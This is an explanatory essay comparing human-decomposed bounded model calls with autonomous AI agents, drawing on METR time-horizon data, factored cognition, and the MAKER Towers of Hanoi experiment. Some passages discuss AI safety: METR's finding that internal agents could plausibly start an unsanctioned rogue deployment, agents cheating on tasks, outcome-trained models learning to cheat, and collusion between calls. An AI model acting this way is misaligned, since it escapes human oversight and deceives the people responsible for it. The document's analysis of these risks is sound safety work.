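# Can people match autonomous AI agents by splitting long tasks into short model calls?

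## What short calls, workflows and agents are

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Someone with a long job, such as adding a feature to a program or running a series of experiments, can hand the whole job to an AI agent and come back when it has finished. They can also split the job into pieces of a few minutes each, give each piece to a model that answers and stops, and assemble the answers themselves. Engineers have a practical interest in how much of the agent's performance a person can recover by splitting the job, and how many hours of human work that takes. These questions also matter for proposals to make AI safer by keeping models from acting on their own over long periods.

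A *bounded call* is one request to a model with a fixed input and output, after which the model stops and keeps no memory. Its *context* is everything the model can read during the call, including instructions, files and earlier results that someone has pasted in. A *workflow* is a sequence of model calls in an order that people or ordinary code fix in advance. An *agent* is a model that works in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and chooses its own next steps until it judges the task done. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes workflows from agents in much the same way in its guide for developers.

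An agent also consists of model calls. A program around the model, called a scaffold, sends the model the history so far, carries out whatever action the model's output specifies, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The model may be the same one that answers short calls. In an agent, however, the history carries over from one call to the next, and the model's output determines what happens next.

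### One feature, built three ways

Suppose a town library wants a wish list on its website, so that members can click a button on a book's page to save the book to a list. The feature needs a new database table, server code that reads and writes the table, and a button and a list on the web page. A *decomposition* is a division of a job into pieces like these, called *subtasks*, with a note of which depend on which. Here, the server code depends on the table's layout, and the page depends on the format of the server's replies.

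There is also a problem that nobody at the library has noticed. The database gives every edition of a book its own number, so if a member saves the hardback of *Middlemarch*, the button on the paperback's page will still be unpressed.

A developer who uses bounded calls starts with the table. The developer writes a *specification* (a statement of what the subtask must produce and how to judge the result), pastes in the existing table definitions, gets back twenty lines, reads them and runs them. The developer then uses the new definition in a second call to get the server code, and uses that code in a third call to get the page. The developer finds the *Middlemarch* problem while clicking around the finished site, traces it to the table, and starts again with a better specification. The new calls include nothing about the mistake unless the developer writes it in.

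For a workflow, the developer writes a script once, and it then runs without anyone present. The script calls the model for the table, the server code and the page in that order, runs some tests, and sends any error message to another call that repairs the page. If a test catches the editions problem, that last call can patch the page, but the fault in the table remains. To fix the table, the script would need a step that goes back to it, and the developer would have had to foresee that need.

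The agent gets a paragraph of instructions. It reads the library's code, builds the table, the server code and the page, and runs the tests. When it hits the failure, it searches the database files, finds the edition numbers, rewrites the table and tests again. The developer comes back to a finished change and reviews it, or comes back to a report of success on a wish list that still has the bug. Either way, the developer has seen none of the steps in between.

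Some safety researchers prefer bounded calls for that reason. A model that answers once and stops cannot pursue a plan across hours of work, and its answer has no effect until a person or a program uses it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) provides some evidence for the worry about agents. It summarises an assessment for which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without people knowing. Bounded calls protect against this only to the extent that somebody reads the outputs, so a developer who pastes code from one call to the next without looking at it loses most of the protection.

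### The time horizon

METR also produces the best-known measure of the length of tasks an agent can complete, called the *time horizon*. It is the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which an AI system's predicted success rate equals a stated level, usually 50%.

For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality tests. An agent then makes six separate attempts at every task, reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR fits a curve to the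 successes and failures.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

where *t* is the time a person needs, *p* is the agent's chance of success, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, whatever *b* is. Take a horizon of eight hours and, to keep the sums easy, *b* = 1. The agent then has an 80% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a thirty-two-hour one. Asking for 80% reliability instead of 50% has cut the horizon to a quarter.

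An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's task times are based on people who are new to the code, so someone who already knew the library's code would build the wish list faster. Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that it hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks.

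*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and reported a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, with horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026 the test's tasks were becoming too short to measure the agents well. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She declined to take the 12 literally, and the interval is too wide to show much more than that the horizon is long.

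METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week means forty hours, that is more than twenty times o3's figure.

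The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so the trend is more reliable than the one-week horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would turn a horizon of five working days into about two, or into more than eleven.

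The update also included open-ended work that no program can score, and agents did worse on it. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, however. On evaluation design, Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models do worse on open-ended work partly because of how developers train them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well where a computer can check the answer at once. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to become clear, as in choosing a research direction.

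Everyday work seems to fall somewhere between the two. In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models do less well on tasks its own employees assign than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. The investor Ramez Naam estimated the gap from internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Faisal reports that Naam calculated real-world horizons at 80% success of about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, sixteen for OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. This is one outsider's estimate, and the adjustment is debatable. Still, nine minutes is about the length of task that a person splitting up a project would give a model anyway.

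### Work that resists splitting

METR counts work as a long task only if it is a coherent unit that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. Searching ten million words for a few facts does not count either, because many people, or many parallel model calls, could share the work. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

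The agents' headline scores therefore come from tasks that METR chose partly because they are hard to split. These tasks mainly test the ability to string steps together. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often seemed to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with the skills for any single step. It attributes the growth in agents' time horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. A person who sequences the steps is therefore doing the part of the work at which agents have been improving.

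However, METR's rule excludes only jobs that anyone could divide without effort. The wish list would pass it because its three pieces depend on one another, even though a developer can divide it up in a minute or two. A great deal of ordinary work falls between those excluded jobs and the debugging example. Its pieces fit together only if someone carries the right information from one to the next, and the time horizon does not measure how well a person with bounded calls would do on it.

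METR's tasks are also self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. The score doesn't include the time people spent writing the specifications and criteria beforehand.

### Four measures of recovered performance

*Recovered performance* is how close human decomposition with bounded calls comes to an agent on the same task. It has four parts: success rate, hours of human work, elapsed time, and the cost of the models and machines. The time horizon covers only success. METR does not report how long agents take, because that varies too much with the provider and the setup.

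The four can differ widely. The following figures for features like the wish list are invented but plausible. With short calls, the developer splits each feature into ten calls and, for each call, spends eight minutes on the specification, one minute waiting and six minutes checking the answer. With the agent, the developer spends 15 minutes writing instructions, leaves it to run for 45 minutes and reviews the result for 25.

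| | Ten bounded calls | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 8 features in 10 | 8 features in 10 |
| Human work per feature | 2 h 20 min | 40 min |
| Elapsed time per feature | 2 h 30 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Model bill per feature | $1 | $9 |

The bounded calls fully match the agent on success, so a benchmark that recorded only success would show a tie. But the developer works three and a half times as long with the calls. At $60 an hour, the extra 100 minutes cost $100, far more than the $8 saved on the model bill. The calls may still be worth using. If the developer would need five hours to build the feature alone, the calls save more than half of that time, and the developer reads every line along the way.

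The gap widens when a developer has several features to build. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. On the figures above, a developer could start three agents one after another and have three reviewed features in about two and a quarter hours, including two hours of human work. Building the same three features with bounded calls would take seven hours of human work. Running the calls in parallel would save little time, because the model runs for only one minute in every fifteen.

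## The case that short calls can match an agent

Some researchers think that people and simple programs can connect short model calls well enough to do whatever a long-running agent does. Most of their arguments come from AI safety research, and the earliest predate useful AI agents by several years. These arguments usually claim both that working in small pieces is safer and that it can be just as capable. The two claims need separate evidence, and some people who argue that the approach is safer make only modest claims about its capability.

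### Services with a fixed scope

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform some task, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. One of these tasks is developing new services. He called this model "comprehensive AI services" and rejected the common picture of advanced AI as a single mind with goals of its own. His model includes agents, but only as one type of product among many.

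He argued that general-purpose autonomous agents "offer no compelling value", and that the services model gives up neither efficiency nor generality. He was more careful about safety, saying that the services model eases the problem of controlling advanced AI but doesn't solve it, and that the same services could help somebody build a dangerous agent.

Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes how such services would carry out a large project, with human institutions as the template. Several AI systems draw up competing plans. Other AI systems advise on problems and trade-offs, and people choose among the plans. Specialised systems then carry out tasks with a defined authority and budget, and the results feed back into the plan. Drexler expects this arrangement to work even when every system is superintelligent. He also thinks it is safer, because a system that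 has to finish an assignment on time and on budget has no open-ended goal that would give it a reason to gather resources or resist correction.

Drexler's tasks have limits on scope and budget, but they don't have to be short. "Build the wish list" has a definite scope, and an agent that worked on it for 45 minutes and then stopped could count as one of his services. His argument therefore supports keeping people in charge of the plan more than it supports replacing that agent with ten calls.

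### Small questions and supervised steps

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed much smaller pieces. The research nonprofit Ought took up the idea under the name *factored cognition*, and its *Factored Cognition* explains it with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, and you may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you see its answer immediately. The copies add 25 hours of thinking. If each copy can also delegate to 100 copies, the second layer adds 2,500 hours, and a third would add 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work.

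But nobody in this tree thinks for more than 15 minutes, and most of the copies don't know the big picture. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that such small contributions can together solve a hard problem. Ought later tested it in experiments with people. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that hard problems are much more difficult to divide than the hypothesis assumes.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a training method. A person answers a hard question by asking a model several easier ones and combining its answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant in the next round. For example, to compare two transit system designs, the person might ask separate questions about cost, usefulness and risks. Eventually the model could make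 the whole comparison itself.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five puzzles. In one, the model had to work out where an item would be after a fixed shuffle of 64 items was repeated many times. To find where an item is after 40 repetitions, the model can ask where it is after 20, and then where an item starting from that position is after another 20. The models learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program split the questions, and the researchers acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

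*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives the goal as assistants that are competitive with unaligned AI. Yet the training method needs only a small gain from splitting the work. If ten copies of a model together do 10% better than one, training can build on that gain in the next round. Christiano and colleagues accept that solving a problem in independent pieces can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole, but the finished model doesn't have to split the work. Someone who runs a project with bounded calls still does, so the inefficiency recurs on every project.

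In Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for keeping tasks split into pieces. In a process-based system, people understand how the task breaks down and supervise each step of reasoning. In an outcome-based system, training adjusts the whole system at once to improve the final result. A process-based system asked whether iron supplements would help someone might search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial and whether its subjects resembled that person, discard those that fail either check, and summarise the rest. A supervisor can judge each of these steps without waiting to see whether the supplements work.

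The capability argument concerns tasks whose outcomes arrive late or never. Nobody can train a model on the results of thirty-year forecasts yet to come due, but people can give it feedback on the steps of a forecast today. The safety argument is that a system trained to raise a final score may eventually learn to cheat, and that judging the steps on their merits leaves no final score to raise.

Ought concedes that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single measure. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems had already replaced more structured ones, which did much worse on standard benchmarks. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to match agents on software, because tests often provide a usable final score. The argument for supervising the process is stronger for forecasting and policy than for software tasks like the wish list.

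Splitting a project into short calls also doesn't change how the model was trained. Developers train current models partly by rewarding successful outcomes, so a person who checks every call is supervising the project's steps, but the model they are using learned partly from outcomes. According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, supervising steps during training is a separate line of research, also called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") since January 2025.

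The AI company Conjecture wanted to build the limits into the system. The stated goal of its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) is "predictably boundable systems", which the company considers far simpler to build than fully aligned AI. Conjecture later described a plan to train language models for specific, predictable tasks, combine them with other components, and use them sparingly. It would automate real workflows this way, then work up to harder ones. Outsiders have had little information with which to test the claim that this approach can handle harder workflows, because Conjecture withheld most of the technical details in 2023 on the grounds that other developers were racing to build powerful AI.

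### A hundred steps

Some simple arithmetic shows what splitting can and can't do. Suppose a job has 100 steps, a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the job. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of success is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

This is true whether one agent takes all the steps or a hundred separate calls take one each. Splitting the job helps only if it makes the individual steps more reliable or if somebody checks the work between steps.

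Let *p* be the chance that an attempt at a step is right, and *c* the chance that a check catches a mistake. If the model gets one retry whenever the check catches something, the chance that the step ends up right is

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,c\,p$$

A perfect check (*c* = 1) raises the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.99%, while a check that catches half the mistakes raises it to about 99.5%. If mistakes are independent, the chance of getting a hundred steps in a row right is about 99% with the perfect check and about 60% with the weaker one.

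| Arrangement | Each step ends up right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 99% | 37% |
| Check catches half the mistakes, one retry | 99.495% | 60% |
| Perfect check, but half the retries repeat the mistake | 99.5% | 61% |
| Perfect check, one independent retry | 99.99% | 99% |

The third row matters because a second call to the same model with the same input is likely to go wrong where the first did. If that happens half the time, a perfect check helps little more than one that misses half the mistakes. False alarms also lower the success rate. If the check in the second row rejected one correct answer in ten, success would fall from 60% to about 55%, because each unnecessary retry is another chance to make a mistake.

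A person could do the checking. At six minutes a check, as in the wish list example, a hundred checks take ten hours. An agent can also check its own work, and METR attributes part of the growth in time horizons to models adapting better to mistakes. So by this arithmetic, bounded calls have an advantage only if the checks between them catch mistakes that the agent would miss or catch later.

### A million moves

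The most striking experiment in favour of splitting uses no human checker. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third. The player moves one disk at a time and may not put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves. When leading models of the time wrote out the whole solution, they were reliable up to five or six disks, which is at most 63 moves, and then failed almost completely. The experiment used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

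Their system, MAKER, is a workflow in the sense used here. Each call makes one move. Its input contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and ordinary code copies both into the next call. The input leaves out all moves before the previous one, which Meyerson and colleagues expect to help because models become less reliable as their context fills up.

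At each step MAKER asks the same question several times and counts identical answers as votes. It stops when one answer is ahead of every other by a margin of *k* votes. In the worst case all the wrong votes go to a single rival, and the chance that the right answer wins is then

$$P(\text{right answer wins})=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

With *p* = 0.99 and a required lead of two votes, each step succeeds 99.99% of the time. A run of a hundred steps then succeeds 99% of the time, the same rate as with a perfect check and an independent retry. Voting takes about two calls per step and no human time.

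The formula requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one. If the model is usually wrong on a step, voting makes the result worse. The formula also assumes that the votes are independent, and they weren't quite. To deal with this, MAKER discards suspicious replies before counting the votes, namely any that break the required format, even if a program could repair them, and any that reach 750 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model treated a disk as movable even though another lay on top of it, found three legal moves instead of one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space.

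Discarding these replies barely changed the average error rate, since there were few of them. The main benefit was fewer steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Without strict filtering, there were many more such steps than the one or two that independent mistakes would have produced in the entire run.

Even with filtering, one step needed 18 rounds of voting. In two of the sample replies for that step, the model misread the same peg and proposed the same illegal move, but it wrote down different resulting positions, so MAKER counted the replies as separate answers. That may have been lucky, since it split the wrong votes between two candidates.

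To choose a model, Meyerson and colleagues measured each model's error rate on a random sample of steps and estimated the cost of a full run. The open model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost, but the service that hosted it was less reliable. They therefore used GPT-4.1 mini, by far the cheapest of the proprietary models, with a required lead of three votes. It made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The run took more than three million calls, nearly all of them in the first three rounds of voting.

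The total number of calls grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. For *s* steps, it grows as *s* log *s*, because the lead required to maintain a fixed level of reliability grows with the logarithm of *s*. At 99% accuracy per step and a target of 95% for the whole job, a hundred steps require a lead of two and a million require a lead of four. The million-step job is ten thousand times longer and needs about twenty thousand times as many calls.

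Voting works less well with longer calls, because votes are useful only if answers match, and long answers seldom match exactly. For the same error rate and the same lead, putting ten steps into each call instead of one raises the cost by about 9%. Putting in a hundred multiplies it by 2.7, and a thousand multiplies it by about 23,000. Someone splitting up a project by hand can therefore use ten-step calls at little extra cost.

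Elapsed time is less encouraging, because the votes on a single move can run at the same time but each move depends on the one before. If every round of calls took five seconds, a million moves would take about two months.

Meyerson and colleagues also argue that the design is safer because each call receives very little information and can affect very little, separate runs make collusion harder, and a small model may be less dangerous than a large one. But no person could read three million replies, so any protection comes from the narrow inputs and outputs. A reply that can only name a disk and list some positions leaves little room for harm, but there is much more when a call writes server code.

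### When nobody supplies the strategy

Every call's prompt included the solution method. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it was to make the only legal move of another disk. Meyerson and colleagues provided the method to separate carrying out a plan from coming up with it. They add that models usually suggest this strategy when they aren't given one. Still, people chose the strategy for the run, decided what counted as a step, and worked out what information each call would need.

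Voting can't detect a mistake in any of those choices. For example, the clockwise rule works for an even number of disks, but with 21 disks it would deliver the stack to the middle peg instead of the third after 2,097,151 moves, even if every call followed its instructions perfectly and every vote was unanimous.

The wish list has the same kind of problem. If the developer asked for the database table ten times, all ten answers might well save books by edition number, because the library's existing tables do, and the vote would then confirm the fault. Voting would also be harder to run, because two correct pieces of server code rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether two answers are equivalent, but that model's mistakes would also affect the vote.

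The experiment also lacks the most relevant comparison, which is with an agent that has tools. It compares a million short calls with a single model writing out a long answer, and Meyerson and colleagues excluded models with tools when they measured error rates. An agent with a command line could solve the puzzle by writing a few lines of code, as they acknowledge in noting that optimal algorithms for it already exist. The result shows that unreliable calls can add up to a very long, exact piece of work, but not that they can match an agent on a task where it has its usual tools.

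In a smaller experiment on multiplication, the model wrote the breakdown itself. One call proposed a way to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine their answers, and other calls voted on the competing proposals. The system split the new problems the same way, up to a fixed depth, and used voting again to choose answers as it combined them. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and reached 95% on six-digit numbers, well above its single-call accuracy. So a model can sometimes supply the breakdown as well as carry out the steps. But multiplication is an easy case, because textbooks explain how to break it down and the problem doesn't change as the work proceeds.

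Meyerson and colleagues say that for less regular work, the method would have to handle an unknown number of steps, different kinds of steps with different error rates, and ideas that agree without matching exactly. They leave open whether some important problems can't be broken into small enough steps, or would take too much computation to break down.

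## The case that splitting the work loses what an agent provides

In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, people decided beforehand what the model would look at and try at each step. Critics of splitting think most difficult work depends on making such decisions along the way, or on an understanding that builds up as the work proceeds. Some of them argued this years before useful agents existed. A company that sells a coding agent later reached a similar view from experience, and has since revised part of it.

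### Choosing what to do next

Holden Karnofsky, who later co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed around 2011 that advanced AI could be built as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. A bounded call is a tool in this sense.

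The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), argued that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. First, people want things done and will pay more for a system that does them. Second, agents will be better at thinking, because choosing what to compute, read and try is a source of intelligence. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs a fraction of the patients of a fixed-size trial. On a simple problem, a learning program that chooses which examples a person should label can reach an error rate of ε with a number of labeled examples that grows as log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε.

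Debugging shows how large that difference can be. Suppose the library's website worked 1,024 changes ago and is broken now, and that a single change broke it. Someone who must pick all the tests in advance has to test all 1,023 versions in between to be sure of finding that change. If they can see each result before picking the next test, they need only ten, because testing the middle version each time rules out half the remaining changes.

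But the developer could choose each of the ten tests instead of the model, and so could a few lines of ordinary code, because the halving rule is known in advance. An agent has the advantage when nobody can write down the rule beforehand and the choices are too frequent or too technical for a person to make them all.

Many of Gwern's other examples are also compatible with bounded calls. One is attention, the mechanism that lets a neural network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input, which every large language model now uses within each call. Others are choices of training data or network design, which developers make before anyone uses the model. A bounded call benefits from all of these as much as an agent does, but it can't open another file or run a test halfway through its answer.

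Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must at least equal the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and so serve as a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting is useless. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can take far more computation to train. The proof therefore applies to the best possible systems of each kind, not necessarily to the agents and models a developer can currently buy.

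Gwern's economic argument is harder to answer. It rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up one part of a process. If people account for a share *h* of the total time, and the machine's part becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h+\frac{1-h}{s}}$$

This can never exceed 1/*h*, however fast the machine gets. In the invented figures for the wish list, the developer's own work takes 140 of the 150 minutes with bounded calls, so even an instant model would save only ten minutes. With the agent, the developer's work takes 40 of the 85 minutes, so an instant model would more than halve the total. Faster models therefore help people who use agents much more than people who use bounded calls. More accurate models could still help people who use bounded calls by letting them write shorter specifications or hand over larger pieces.

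Gwern also expects the person's contribution to shrink because of what happened in "advanced chess", where each side is a person with a chess program. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by people's mistakes, including slips of the mouse, and people now mostly prepare openings. However, chess programs already have a definition of a win, so a player has nothing to add that is comparable to what a library's developer may know, such as that members think of *Middlemarch* as one book.

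### Problems that people cannot split

John Wentworth criticized factored cognition in a 2022 post that he called a rant and did not fully endorse. He thought anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people would know that people are bad at dividing up intellectual work. One of his examples is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contracts to get a much better contract. He had seen the same thing with product designers and engineers. He argued that businesses have strong financial reasons to solve this problem but still have no general solution. A developer who writes specifications for a model is in roughly the same position as the owner.

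He also pointed to one of Ought's experiments, in which people took turns of about five minutes on a programming puzzle and left notes in a shared document. A participant told him that people used up their turns catching up on the notes and repeated one another's work. Eventually somebody would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle in five minutes. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that he had predicted a poor result, but would have been much more optimistic with 30 minutes per person. The length of the pieces matters for models too, though a model can read the notes in seconds.

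Another commenter objected that companies with hundreds of employees achieve things their founders could not achieve alone. Wentworth answered that this misses the point, because a group of 100 can always let one member do the hard part for a month. Factored cognition requires the group to succeed when nobody does more than a small, simple piece.

Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, and mentions production lines and competitive markets. But he objects that a scheme for aligning AI would have to divide every subproblem at every level, and a single one that people can't divide would spoil the result. If 99% of subproblems can be divided and a project contains 100 of them, the chance that all of them can be divided is 37%, assuming they are independent. A hundred steps at 99% accuracy have the same chance of all being correct, but voting and retries don't improve the odds for subproblems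 because they can't make an indivisible problem divisible.

In an everyday project where 99 of 100 pieces can be split, the developer can split those and do the last one by hand or give it to an agent. The last piece stops the project only if the rules forbid anyone to work on it for long, a limit some safety proposals would place on models. It may also take hours to find out which piece can't be split.

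Wentworth is much more optimistic about splitting up mathematics than about splitting up anything that involves the real world. One likely reason is that the statement of a proved lemma contains everything the next step needs, so a mathematician can use it without knowing the proof. A database table may leave out something the next step needs, as the two editions of *Middlemarch* show.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on AI alignment for many years, doubted that human organisations are a good guide to how well copies of a model could divide work, because economists' explanations of why organisations are inefficient depend on people having different interests, while copies of one model would share a goal. Organisations also limit their number of coordinators because people are expensive, whereas more copies of a model would cost little.

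Wentworth answered that coordination is hard even among people who want the same thing, because they don't know how much their choices burden one another. The startups he had worked at had about 20 people, most of them sincerely trying to help, and still had many coordination problems. Another participant supported him with the example of a shared house in the early months of Covid. The housemates trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaways and walks. They then agreed that everyone could do as they liked but had to pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they incurred. Most of the negotiating stopped, because the price showed the housemates how much their choices burdened the others.

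Wei Dai replied that hard coordination work may not matter if there is unlimited free labour to do it. Short calls to a model come close to that, but the developer who coordinates them has limited time and has to be paid. In the wish list example, nearly all the work is coordination. Shah made a more helpful point, which Wentworth accepted, that an organisation has to teach a procedure to every employee, whereas someone who works out a good procedure for a model can reuse it in every call with no extra work. This favours workflows for jobs that recur often, such as adding the same kind of page to a website, but does little for a project that nobody has done before.

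### Understanding that no part has

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, raised a related doubt in 2018 about Christiano's training method, which combines the answers of many short-lived assistants. He imagined workers who know only arithmetic, are clever enough to learn algebra in a day, and then disappear. He asked how, in practice, any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. He chose this example because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for a person without calculus to use it in a design.

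The workers might succeed by following rules for a larger computation that none of them understood. Yudkowsky compared this to John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a person who speaks only English produces fluent Chinese by following written instructions. He argued that the workers' good intentions would then give no protection, because none of them could tell whether the whole system was doing harm.

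Christiano denied that he was relying on good parts to add up to a good whole. He wanted to start with weak systems that do no dangerous optimisation, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He thought people with little time could still converge on good enough answers, and he saw the rest of the dispute as being about how far thinking can be divided. He hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results. But he thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the approach fail.

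Someone using bounded calls today faces a milder version of the problem. A current model starts each call with knowledge of calculus and a good deal of Hessian-free optimisation, but without knowledge of the project, including what it tried in the last nine calls and why the developer rejected two of the results. The developer has that knowledge and, unlike Yudkowsky's workers, is still there the next day. This works as long as one person can understand the whole project, which is harder in work like METR's example of debugging a complex system, where each fix makes sense only in the light of earlier failures.

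His point about safety applies even to small projects. Suppose one call writes server code that returns a member's wish list to anyone who supplies the membership number, and another writes a page of book reviews that shows each reviewer's membership number. Someone checking either piece alone could approve it, but together they let anyone see what those reviewers want to borrow. Reading each output carefully doesn't guarantee that anyone will check how the pieces interact.

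### Decisions that nobody wrote down

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, came to distrust splitting work while building products. In June 2025 its co-founder Walden Yan published an essay, "Don't Build Multi-Agents". *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), a write-up of a session with Yan, compares dividing a task among agents to a game of telephone, in which critical information can get lost.

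Yan's main reason was that actions carry unstated decisions, for example about style or how to handle unusual cases. Suppose one call writes the wish list's server code while another writes its web page. The server code removes a book when the member presses the button a second time, but the page ignores a second press and has a separate link for removing the book. Each piece satisfies the developer's request, but the feature doesn't work when they are combined.

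In his own example, Yan imagined dividing a copy of the mobile game *Flappy Bird* between two agents that couldn't see each other's work, and their pieces didn't match. Floyd recounts in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* that giving both agents the full task didn't solve the problem either. The original request can't include choices that the other agent has yet to make. Yan therefore wanted later agents to receive the full record of what earlier ones had done, according to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the essay. Cognition concluded that running several agents in collaboration "only results in fragile systems", though it deliberately limited this claim to 2025.

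This is mostly an argument against making the calls in parallel. A developer who makes ten calls in order can paste the finished server code into the call that writes the page, and that code shows what a second press does. Working in order also adds little to the developer's time. But the code doesn't show which alternatives the earlier call rejected, or why, and the effect of losing those reasons would have to be measured.

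LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* (2025), a reply from a company that makes tools for building agents, points out that systems that mainly read are easier to divide than systems that write. For example, ten calls could search different parts of the library's code in parallel for uses of the edition number without interfering with one another, because none of them would be changing the code.

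A single agent with a complete history has its own problems. One maker of coding agents told Anthropic, for an article about Anthropic's customers, that inconsistency had been the main failure before the latest models. Some runs worked, but output quality fell as the context grew. The maker puts much of its engineering into detecting when an agent has gone off track and steering it back.

Cognition (2026) announced in April that "the landscape is different" and that it had built a few specific multi-agent arrangements into Devin. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), the company now finds that such systems work best when one agent at a time makes changes and the others advise. For work that might take a week, a manager agent divides the job, gives the pieces to other agents and combines the results. The manager can also correct a child agent partway through its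 task, which is impossible with a bounded call. Cognition dismisses loose networks of agents that negotiate with each other as "mostly a distraction".

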